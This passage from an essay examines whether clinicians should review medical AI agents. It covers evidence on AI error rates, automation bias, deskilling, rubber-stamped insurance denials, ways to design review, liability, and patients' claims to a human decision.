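Correct advice can also fail to help the patient. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a fictional teenager with kidney disease whose parent asks a chatbot for low-salt meal plans. The plans don't account for the family's budget, the food they like or what the school cafeteria serves, so the teenager doesn't stick to them, and his doctor never learns what the chatbot recommended. The story fits the result from Boston, where clinicians' plans were more practical than AMIE's.

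### Severe harm and failures to act

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured harm directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. The study used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug, by how much they would help or harm the patient. The study then tested what 31 language models recommended in these cases. Their recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model.

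About 77 percent of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A doctor who reviews a list of proposed orders can spot a dangerous dose, but she will notice a missing test only if she has thought about the case herself. Requiring approval for each action doesn't solve this, because an omission triggers no request for approval.

*First, do NOHARM* is poor support for the claim that AI errs more than clinicians, because the best models beat generalist physicians on safety by about 10 percentage points on the same cases. The models' safety correlated only moderately with their scores on standard benchmarks, so a hospital that picks the model with the best scores may not get the safest one.

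All of these tests concern advice, but an agent also has to carry out its decisions in a patient's record. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated hospital system with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by physicians. One task is to look up a patient's latest magnesium level and, if it is low, order a replacement dose according to given instructions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70 percent of the tasks. It completed 85 percent of the tasks that only required finding information, but 54 percent of those that required changing the record or placing an order.

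That difference supports giving an agent permission to read records before permission to change them. But the figures are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. A later agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 91 percent of the original tasks, and much stronger models have come out since. Many of the early failures were also commands in the wrong format, which a real ordering system would probably have rejected, wasting time but hurting no one. The researchers also did not measure how often junior doctors make similar errors, such as ordering the wrong dose of magnesium.

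### Which comparison is fair

People who want more autonomy for AI often point out that clinicians err too, and they are right that an agent doesn't have to be perfect. An agent may err less than a family doctor with forty messages to answer before lunch but not less than a specialist with an hour to spare, so the fair comparison is with whatever would otherwise happen to the patient.

The woman with stomach pain who asks a chatbot at 11 p.m. would otherwise probably use a search engine, call a telephone advice line or worry until morning. No doctor is available to examine her, so it would be unfair to require the chatbot to match one. Researchers could randomly assign people with real symptoms to a chatbot or to their usual sources, then count how many of those who needed urgent care got it in time. The Oxford study also compared chatbots with people's usual sources, though with imaginary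 symptoms, and found that the chatbots did no better.

An AI agent that renews prescriptions should be compared with how the clinic actually handles renewals, which may be a doctor signing a batch of them between appointments. The comparison should count harmful renewals and patients who went without tablets while they waited. Utah's trials report how often the agent agrees with doctors, but this does not show which of them errs more, because either could be right when they disagree.

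For urgent care visits, researchers should compare the agent with a clinician who can examine the patient and read the chart. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own, which would fix the main flaw in the AMIE comparison. Researchers would then need to follow the patients for some weeks to see which serious illnesses the clinician or the agent had missed.

For a rare disease, the obvious comparison is with a specialist team, so Microsoft arguably compared its system with the wrong doctors. Microsoft would presumably reply that there are too few specialists, a shortage Begeek describes as the company's main argument for the technology. If a patient has to wait six months for a specialist, the fair comparison during that time is with the generalist she already has, which makes the Microsoft study more relevant than its critics allow.

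Decisions with no agreed right answer, such as whether to start a blood thinner, require the most demanding test. For blood thinners, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the agent or to a clinician and count strokes and serious bleeds, probably for a year or more. They should report the worst errors separately from the overall error rate, because an agent could make fewer mistakes than doctors and still cause more deaths.

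By these standards, the claim that AI errs more than clinicians already looks false for naming a diagnosis from written information. The evidence on interviewing patients is thinner but fairly favourable to AI, at least when the AI asks the questions and a doctor is watching. The claim could still be true for unsupervised treatment by a general-purpose agent, which neither the Los Angeles nor the Boston clinic tested because a clinician kept control of treatment in both.

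Review might help even when an agent has a lower error rate than its reviewer, provided the two make different mistakes. There is some evidence that they do. In the Los Angeles visits, the AI was better at following guidelines and spotting warning signs in the record, while the physicians were better at adapting when the patient mentioned something new. A physician who errs more often than the AI could therefore still catch some of its errors, but only if she forms her own view of the patient instead of accepting the AI's.

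## Whether a clinician who reviews the AI catches its errors

Premise 3 of the safety argument holds that a clinician who reviews an agent's decisions removes more errors than she adds. The inequality for when review is worthwhile implies that this condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves. If all errors are equally bad and the agent errs in 1 percent of cases, she must be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to make a right one wrong.

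### When the AI's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people both overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly. The experiment shows how badly wrong suggestions can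 mislead doctors, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because a hospital would presumably not keep a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time.

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who should have been harder to mislead because they had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who got error-free recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent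 for the other group.

Those averages probably understate the effect of reading wrong advice, because half of the misled group's cases came with sound advice and, as NEJM Clinician reports, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from one group missing good advice rather than from bad advice doing harm. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did have a baseline, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

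In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether cancer cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned their initial answer for the AI's 67 times, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure did not make switches from a right answer to a wrong one more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

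Automation bias does much less damage if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI for examining lung tissue was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Doctors lost accuracy by adopting a wrong answer in only 12 readings, and overall the AI made them considerably more accurate. Some doctors also resist bad advice well. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong answers with convincing explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21 percent, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

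The results may be mixed partly because some answers are harder to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to the machine more when its output is hard to verify independently.

Explanations from the AI don't reliably help doctors spot its bad reasoning, although developers often propose them for this purpose. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found much the same with written reasoning. Doctors who had seen a biased answer did not recover when the researchers showed them how the model had reached it.

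### When the AI was right and the doctor changes it

Doctors can also trust AI too little. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, about a randomised study of 227 radiologists. By one standard measure, the AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78 percent of them. Yet its help did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar's team calls this automation neglect. Warning doctors to be more sceptical of AI would make this problem worse, and telling them to trust AI would worsen automation bias.

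In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement that a clinic might adopt for a medical agent. A version of Google's AMIE interviewed patients by text without giving them a diagnosis or advice. It then wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. Later, an experienced doctor read the note and the transcript, made any edits, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

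Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same rules. The reviewing doctors did not know who or what had written each note. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53.3 percent for the early-career doctors and 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

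The reviewers' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. When the same reviewers edited the early-career doctors' notes, they improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. This is consistent with the arithmetic in premise 3, since a better draft has fewer errors for a reviewer to fix and more correct content that an edit could make worse.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 13. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which may have lowered scores without endangering anyone. They also often added advice to escalate the patient's care, and one such edit could matter more than several worse-worded diagnoses. The effect on treatment plans was smaller. The reviewers were new to this way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues say their study probably underestimates clinicians.

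A reviewer can also miss errors because she never sees the relevant facts. Each scenario came with ten warning signs that a good interviewer should ask about. AMIE covered 64.2 percent of them, more than either group of clinicians. The reviewer could read the whole transcript, but if nobody asked about fainting, nothing in it will suggest that the patient fainted. Such a gap is as easy to overlook as the omissions in *First, do NOHARM*.

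### Doctors with AI against AI alone

A 2024 trial made many people doubt that doctors and AI work well together. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors a language model and others only their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, of the 50 doctors, those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

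Later results are better for the doctors. *AI Consilium* describes a follow-up trial on how to treat patients, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In reviews published in 2026, doctors with AI did better on average than doctors alone, although the effect varies a lot and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Researchers have not reliably found that a doctor with AI does better than AI alone.

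Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem by designing the collaboration more carefully. They customised GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed and comment on both. The 70 doctors scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent if they answered first and then consulted it, and 85 percent if they could use it from the start. The AI alone scored 87 percent (the paper's abstract gives 90), not significantly different from the doctors' score with either method. The gap seen in 2024 between the AI alone and doctors using it had nearly closed, but the doctors still made no detectable improvement on the AI's own score.

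When the doctors answered first, the AI was in effect reviewing them. Seeing its opinion raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The reviewers of AMIE's diagnoses improved 4 and made 13 worse. The studies used different tasks and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a clinic might prevent more errors by having software check its doctors, who would still make the decisions, than by having doctors check its software.

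Doctors sometimes catch the AI's errors. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented facts in 6.5 percent of AMIE's responses. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE caught most of these, and together they made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the invented facts as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. A doctor can easily check that against the patient's records, which may be why review worked better here than on the diagnoses in the AMIE scenarios.

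### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

The doctors in these experiments were trying to judge each case, but outside experiments, review can become a formality. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records that show how this worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. A program checked whether each claim was for a test or procedure that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor. These doctors would "literally click and submit," as one former Cigna doctor put it, signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

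Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor signed 121,000 of the denials. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected cases without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that no one is denied care, because the reviews take place after treatment.

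According to Healthcare Dive, Cigna also says that the program does not use AI. The case is therefore evidence about how reviewers behave, whether or not the software they review is AI. If an AI wrote a fluent reason for each denial, reviewers could sign the denials without reading them at least as easily.

One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that a Maryland physician had for his own bone pain. The test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna considered it medically unnecessary and rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor finally read his records and overruled the insurer. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal, so it would rarely have learned of its mistakes.

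Singapore's IMDA recommends timing reviewers to detect rubber-stamping, but this helps only if someone is prepared to slow the reviews down. Cigna had the timings and gave its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared, yet it let the practice continue.

In April 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August 2026, shows that they were still taking testimony and had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action.

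### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A doctor generally has to be able to do a task herself to catch an AI's mistakes in it, and she gets less practice if the AI does most of it. The best-known evidence of the resulting loss of skill, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. As she looks, AI software can mark possible adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the screen.

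Four Polish centres introduced this software in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

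The study was observational, and Zhou warns that the patients before and after may have differed. It also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which makes the fall harder to explain. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The adenoma detection rate with the AI switched on also raises doubts about deskilling as the whole explanation. It was 25.3 percent, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, which is lower than the same centres' rate before they got the AI. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. Either the Polish doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out this benefit, or something else had changed at the centres.

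A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. For the experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3 percent before AI to 26.7 with it and 27.2 afterwards. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline in doctors' performance without AI over three years, although they may have improved over that time for other reasons.

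The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by their final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That may not help a clinic that plans to keep its AI, because its doctors would continue to use it, as the Polish doctors did. Such a clinic could test its doctors without AI every few months.

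### How Swedish radiologists and AI shared the work

The best evidence that doctors and AI can do better together comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or one supported by AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

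In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. If that means 44 percent fewer readings, only about one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

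Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group. It correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, so the AI group did not have a higher rate of false alarms. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, and found 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20 percent, and it did.

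In this trial, a radiologist looked at every image and the software mostly determined where a second look was worthwhile, which is different from a doctor approving an agent's decisions. The software provided both risk scores and marks, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show that the radiologists were needed for every image.

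Mammography also suits review unusually well. The radiologist has all the evidence that the software has, and within about two years the screening programme learns about most of the cancers it missed. A doctor who reviews an agent's advice on an 80-year-old's blood pressure has neither advantage.

### What makes review work

Review can remove more errors than it adds, as it seems to have done in the cardiology trial, but a clinic can't assume it will. Five conditions should help, though some have better support than others. They are inferred from separate studies, so a clinic would have to test them together.

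The reviewer should record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether she reached the same answer herself or just accepted the AI's. The direct evidence for this order is weak. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well overall as those who saw it second, and scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI in that trial was better than the doctors, so following it was usually a good idea. A fair test would plant errors in the AI's answers and compare how many the doctors catch in each order.

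Having doctors record their own answer before they see the AI's is not enough by itself. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this and still abandoned 38 correct answers. A clinic could also require a second doctor to review any case where the first doctor and the AI disagree. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis wasn't independent of that view. Withholding the doctor's answer until the model has finished would be safer than relying on an instruction.

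Proper review may take longer than clinics hope. Overseeing AMIE took about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation. If a clinic gives a doctor 20 minutes to approve 40 renewals, she has 30 seconds for each and won't be able to read many charts, even if the clinic's policy requires careful review.

A clinician who reviews the AI's work needs the raw facts, such as the lab results, the images and the patient's own words, because a summary can leave out a detail that would have changed her mind. Even a complete record may not be enough, so she should be able to phone the patient and ask what the agent didn't, without having to justify the delay.

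A clinic can find out whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security does this with images of weapons in X-rays of ordinary bags. A clinic could add orders with wrong doses for invented patients to a doctor's queue and block those orders from reaching a pharmacy. If the doctor caught 25 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate would probably lie between about 36 and 64 percent, which is precise enough to reveal a reviewer who approves orders without checking them. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, including failures to order a needed test, or the clinic will measure only how well she spots obvious mistakes.

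Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* notes that radiologists who read mostly normal images may become more likely to miss abnormal ones. A doctor has the same problem if 99 of every 100 orders she reviews from an agent are correct.

Finally, the clinic should record every override and what happened to the patient afterwards. Counting edits alone would not show whether they helped. The doctors who reviewed AMIE's notes made many changes, but independent raters found that the changes worsened more diagnoses than they improved. The clinic should also record cases where a doctor first disagreed with the AI and then deferred to it. With this information, it could estimate how often review corrects an error and how often it creates one.

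### Giving the doctor and the AI separate cases

Rajpurkar proposes that doctors and AI mostly stop sharing cases. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and doctors would handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. This follows from the study of 227 radiologists, in which AI advice helped most when the AI was confident and the doctor was not, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

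ChestLink and DERM already work roughly this way, clearing some patients and passing the others to specialists. In breast screening, researchers have tested versions in which the software clears the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the software cleared between 20 and 70 percent of all mammograms, depending on the study.

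If an AI decides cases without a doctor's review when its confidence is high, the doctor can't defer to its answers or wrongly override them, and she has more time for difficult patients. But nobody catches the mistakes the AI makes in those cases.

In an invented example, an AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 patients and wrong about 7 of those, or 1 percent. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 1 percent of the right answers would remove 3.5 errors and add about 7, so the clinic should leave those patients to the AI. If she wrongly changed only 0.1 percent, she would add about 0.7, and her review would prevent about three errors. But she could also prevent three errors by spending that time on the other 300 patients, if the extra attention cut her error rate there from 15 to 14 percent. A clinic can't tell whether its doctors should review the AI's confident answers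 or leave those patients to the AI without measuring how the doctors perform under both arrangements.

Dividing cases between the AI and the clinician also requires the AI to detect when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that a related approach, withholding an AI's uncertain advice from clinicians, limited the harm from automation bias but led them to miss more cases of disease. Dividing cases may have the same drawback.

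In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, women's views varied more on the proposed sorting than on any other way of using AI. Those in favour thought radiologists' expertise should go to complex, high-risk mammograms and were willing to let AI alone read very low-risk ones. Others preferred that a radiologist see every mammogram.

The proposal is most convincing for images, where the AI has the same evidence as a doctor. An agent that renews prescriptions may be confident only because it never asked about the patient's fall last winter. A clinic that let the agent handle apparently simple renewals alone would need to send a random sample of them to a doctor who talks to the patient and decides without seeing the agent's answer. If the doctor would have refused some renewals that the agent approved, the clinic would know that the agent's confidence is a poor way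 to decide which renewals need a doctor.

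## Who answers for the decision, and what patients are owed

Suppose AI agents became clearly more accurate than clinicians, and reviewers added more errors than they removed. The safety argument for human control would then fail, but two other arguments would survive, because neither depends on who makes fewer mistakes. One of them is about who answers for a decision that harms a patient:

1. When a clinical decision harms a patient, someone must be able to explain it, face punishment if it was negligent, and pay for the harm.
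2. A machine can do none of these things.
3. Nobody can do them on the machine's behalf.

Therefore a person must make the decision.

Premise 1 combines three demands that don't always apply together. If a patient bleeds on a blood thinner that her doctor chose correctly, she deserves an explanation, but nobody deserves punishment. New Zealand has largely separated payment from blame. A public scheme compensates patients for treatment injuries without proof of fault, and a separate commissioner handles complaints. A legal system can therefore assign the three demands to different people or bodies instead of requiring whoever made the decision to meet them all.

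Premise 2 is mostly true. An agent has no money or licence to lose, and the threat of a lawsuit won't make it more careful. It can explain its decision, but a language model's explanation may be plausible without matching what produced the answer. Doctors' explanations can have the same flaw. A log of what the agent read and did would be better evidence than either explanation, since it could show that the agent had opened the message in which the patient mentioned fainting.

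### The responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) supports premise 3. The law has long held manufacturers and operators responsible for their machines, but he argued that this no longer works for machines that learn. Such a machine can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, even in principle, so in his view neither can be morally responsible or liable for what it does. He argued that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that "cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription".

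Suppose a woman mentions in a message that she fainted on Sunday, and a renewal agent reads it but renews her blood-pressure tablets anyway. She faints again on the stairs and breaks her hip. The developer never told the agent to ignore fainting, the clinic had tested it on 500 cases without finding the problem, and the doctor never saw the order. All three can truthfully say that they did not foresee this.

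But a developer can foresee that its agent will make errors without predicting any particular one. If it knows the agent gets 1 percent of renewals wrong, it can expect about 1,000 wrong ones in the next 100,000, and it can buy insurance. Employers already pay for their employees' negligence at work, including negligence they could not have predicted. Matthias's gap then remains only for blame, since possibly nobody was careless. A patient can find that hard to accept, but wanting someone to blame would be a poor reason to bring the doctor back if the agent that replaced him or her caused fewer broken hips.

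The gap also exists without AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that modern institutions spread tasks over many people and technologies, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to work out who is responsible. A patient who gets the wrong drug in a hospital may already have trouble finding out whether the doctor, the pharmacist or the ordering software was at fault.

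### Suing a company

A company can therefore answer for an agent, at least financially. It often has more money than a doctor, and it can correct a fault in every clinic at once. A regulator could also license the agent and suspend the licence if it performed badly. Participants in PHTI's workshop on AI prescribing thought "AI licensure" worth exploring. But in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, rules out licensing AI as a physician.

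Patients may find it difficult to win a case against a company. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, warns that they may struggle to find out how the software works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the harm. The parties may blame each other, and their contracts may already have shifted liability between them.

Courts can get around part of this problem. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information it controls. A developer that deleted its agent's logs could then lose a case it might have won by producing them. Berz also argues that good statistics are not enough to settle who acted responsibly, because they can hide systematic harm to a minority group. For example, an AI could miss fewer skin cancers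 than dermatologists overall but more in patients with dark skin. Berz would base responsibility on whether the institution validated the system and whether the system's output can be explained, and would keep the clinician legally accountable for the decision.

Keeping a doctor formally in charge can also help the developer escape liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A rule that a human must always decide could give every developer the same defence.

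### The doctor who only signs

A doctor who approves each renewal in 30 seconds is poorly placed to answer for the results. She has a licence that a regulator can take away, and probably insurance that can pay a harmed patient. But she can't explain her decision on a case she barely looked at. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in 1.2 seconds couldn't have explained theirs either.

Placing all the blame on the doctor is also unfair to her. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" position in which health systems expect doctors to rely on opaque tools and still hold them fully accountable for the outcome. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that putting all the liability on the user of an algorithm "seems misguided", because the developer, the vendor or the organisation that bought the technology is often better placed to reduce the risk.

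The AMA turned this view into detailed proposals in 2026. Its October framework gives separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard between AI and patients when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses make one party to a contract cover the other's legal losses.

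In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a particular product should be responsible if this leads to a harmful error. The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may have no way to check.

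The AMA represents doctors, who would like less liability, but the proposal is reasonable where doctors lack control. Much depends on the words "as intended". If a developer's instructions tell doctors to verify every output independently, a doctor who skips one check has arguably not used the product as intended and may lose her protection. Protecting doctors could also leave patients worse off if developers could still rely on licensing agreements like the one in Alabama, because neither the doctor nor the developer would then pay. Compulsory insurance doesn't help patients if the insured company isn't liable.

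The shield also weakens the argument that the doctor should decide because she answers for the result. If the law excuses her when she follows the AI, she answers for much less. The AMA could fairly reply that she would still answer for her own mistakes, such as accepting a recommendation for penicillin when she knows the patient is allergic. But the company would then answer for its part, and if companies can do that, answerability doesn't require a person to make every decision. PHTI reports a similar view from its workshop, that innovators may need to assume liability for what their systems do autonomously.

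### Values, consent and loyalty

The other argument is that a correct decision is only part of what a clinician owes a patient:

1. The right treatment often depends on what the patient values.
2. Consent requires a conversation about the options and those values.
3. The patient can rely on that conversation only if she trusts the other party to be loyal to her.
4. Only a person can hold such a conversation and owe such loyalty.

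Therefore a person must take part in the decision.

Premise 1 is true, but it supports the patient's authority, not the doctor's. Until well into the 20th century, doctors often decided what was best for patients without asking them. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) call the rise of patient autonomy since then probably the most impressive change in the relationship between patients and doctors. A doctor who chooses a treatment without finding out what the patient wants fails that patient much as a machine would.

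In practice, the consent conversation is sometimes a form that the patient signs minutes before the procedure. Ranisch and Salloch describe agents that could ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent. Such an agent could answer the same question repeatedly, at any hour. But a text-based agent would be worse than a clinician at noticing that a patient who types "fine" has gone pale.

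Premise 3 is the most persuasive part. A sick person depends on an expert whose advice she can't fully check, and she may have to reveal things she has told nobody else. The law could impose a duty of loyalty on the company behind an agent, as it does on trustees who manage other people's money. But the company could change the agent's instructions overnight to favour a cheaper drug, and patients would probably not notice. A doctor who gets the same instruction can refuse it or warn her patient. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, and one who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend surgery. So loyalty is a good reason to regulate who pays for medical advice, from doctors or agents, and also a reason to keep some people in the process who can refuse such instructions.

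Premise 4 is harder to judge. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual case for replacing flawed human decision-makers overlooks. These considerations matter much more in some clinical decisions than in others.

### A renewal, a cancer and a ventilator

The man who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years agreed to the treatment when he started it, and there is usually little new to discuss unless the side effects have begun to bother him. An agent could ask whether he wants to continue and pass him to a clinician if he hesitates. The argument from values and loyalty gives almost no reason to have a person approve every such renewal.

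In cancer treatment, by contrast, two options can be medically similar but affect a patient's life very differently. In a British trial of treatments for early prostate cancer, about 3 percent of the men had died of the disease after 15 years, with no significant difference between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring. The cancer had spread in about 9 percent of the men in the monitoring group and 5 percent of the others, but surgery more often left men with leaking urine or erection problems. A more accurate diagnosis can't determine which of these risks a particular man should accept.

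He needs a good conversation about his options, and an AI could provide some of it, perhaps better than a surgeon who has only ten minutes. Some men would rather discuss erections with an AI. But many people don't know what they value until they talk it through, and the way someone presents the options can push them towards one. He should at least be able to talk with a clinician who owes him loyalty and has no stake in his choice, which may mean someone other than the surgeon.

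Suppose a woman has been on a ventilator for three weeks after a stroke and can't communicate. Her son thinks she would want to stop treatment, and her daughter disagrees. The woman can't consent, and nobody can reverse the decision once she has died. Relatives aren't especially good at judging what a patient would want. A 2006 review of 16 studies found that the people who would decide for a patient predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68 percent of the time.

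An AI that had read the woman's letters and medical history might better predict what she would have wanted, and the family might want to see its prediction. They would still need someone to tell them honestly how likely she is to recover, and to share the responsibility so that the daughter doesn't feel she killed her mother. A person should make this decision even if an AI's prediction is better. Requiring a person also adds little burden here, because intensive care units already have clinicians on duty and the decision can usually wait a day.

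### A right that patients could waive

Some people hold that everyone has a right to a human decision, whatever its quality. Their case rests largely on dignity. A person can imagine what it is like to lose a leg or be refused a treatment, and can make an exception for a reason nobody anticipated, whereas software handles the patient as a set of data. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a version of this right, the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that may significantly affect them.

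The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubted the case for a right to a human decision, which he studied mainly in government decisions such as bail and welfare. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he found each possible justification for it inadequate and proposed a right to better decisions instead, whether humans or machines make them. That would be a good substitute in the renewal case but a poor one in the ventilator case, where part of what the family needs is for a human to be involved.

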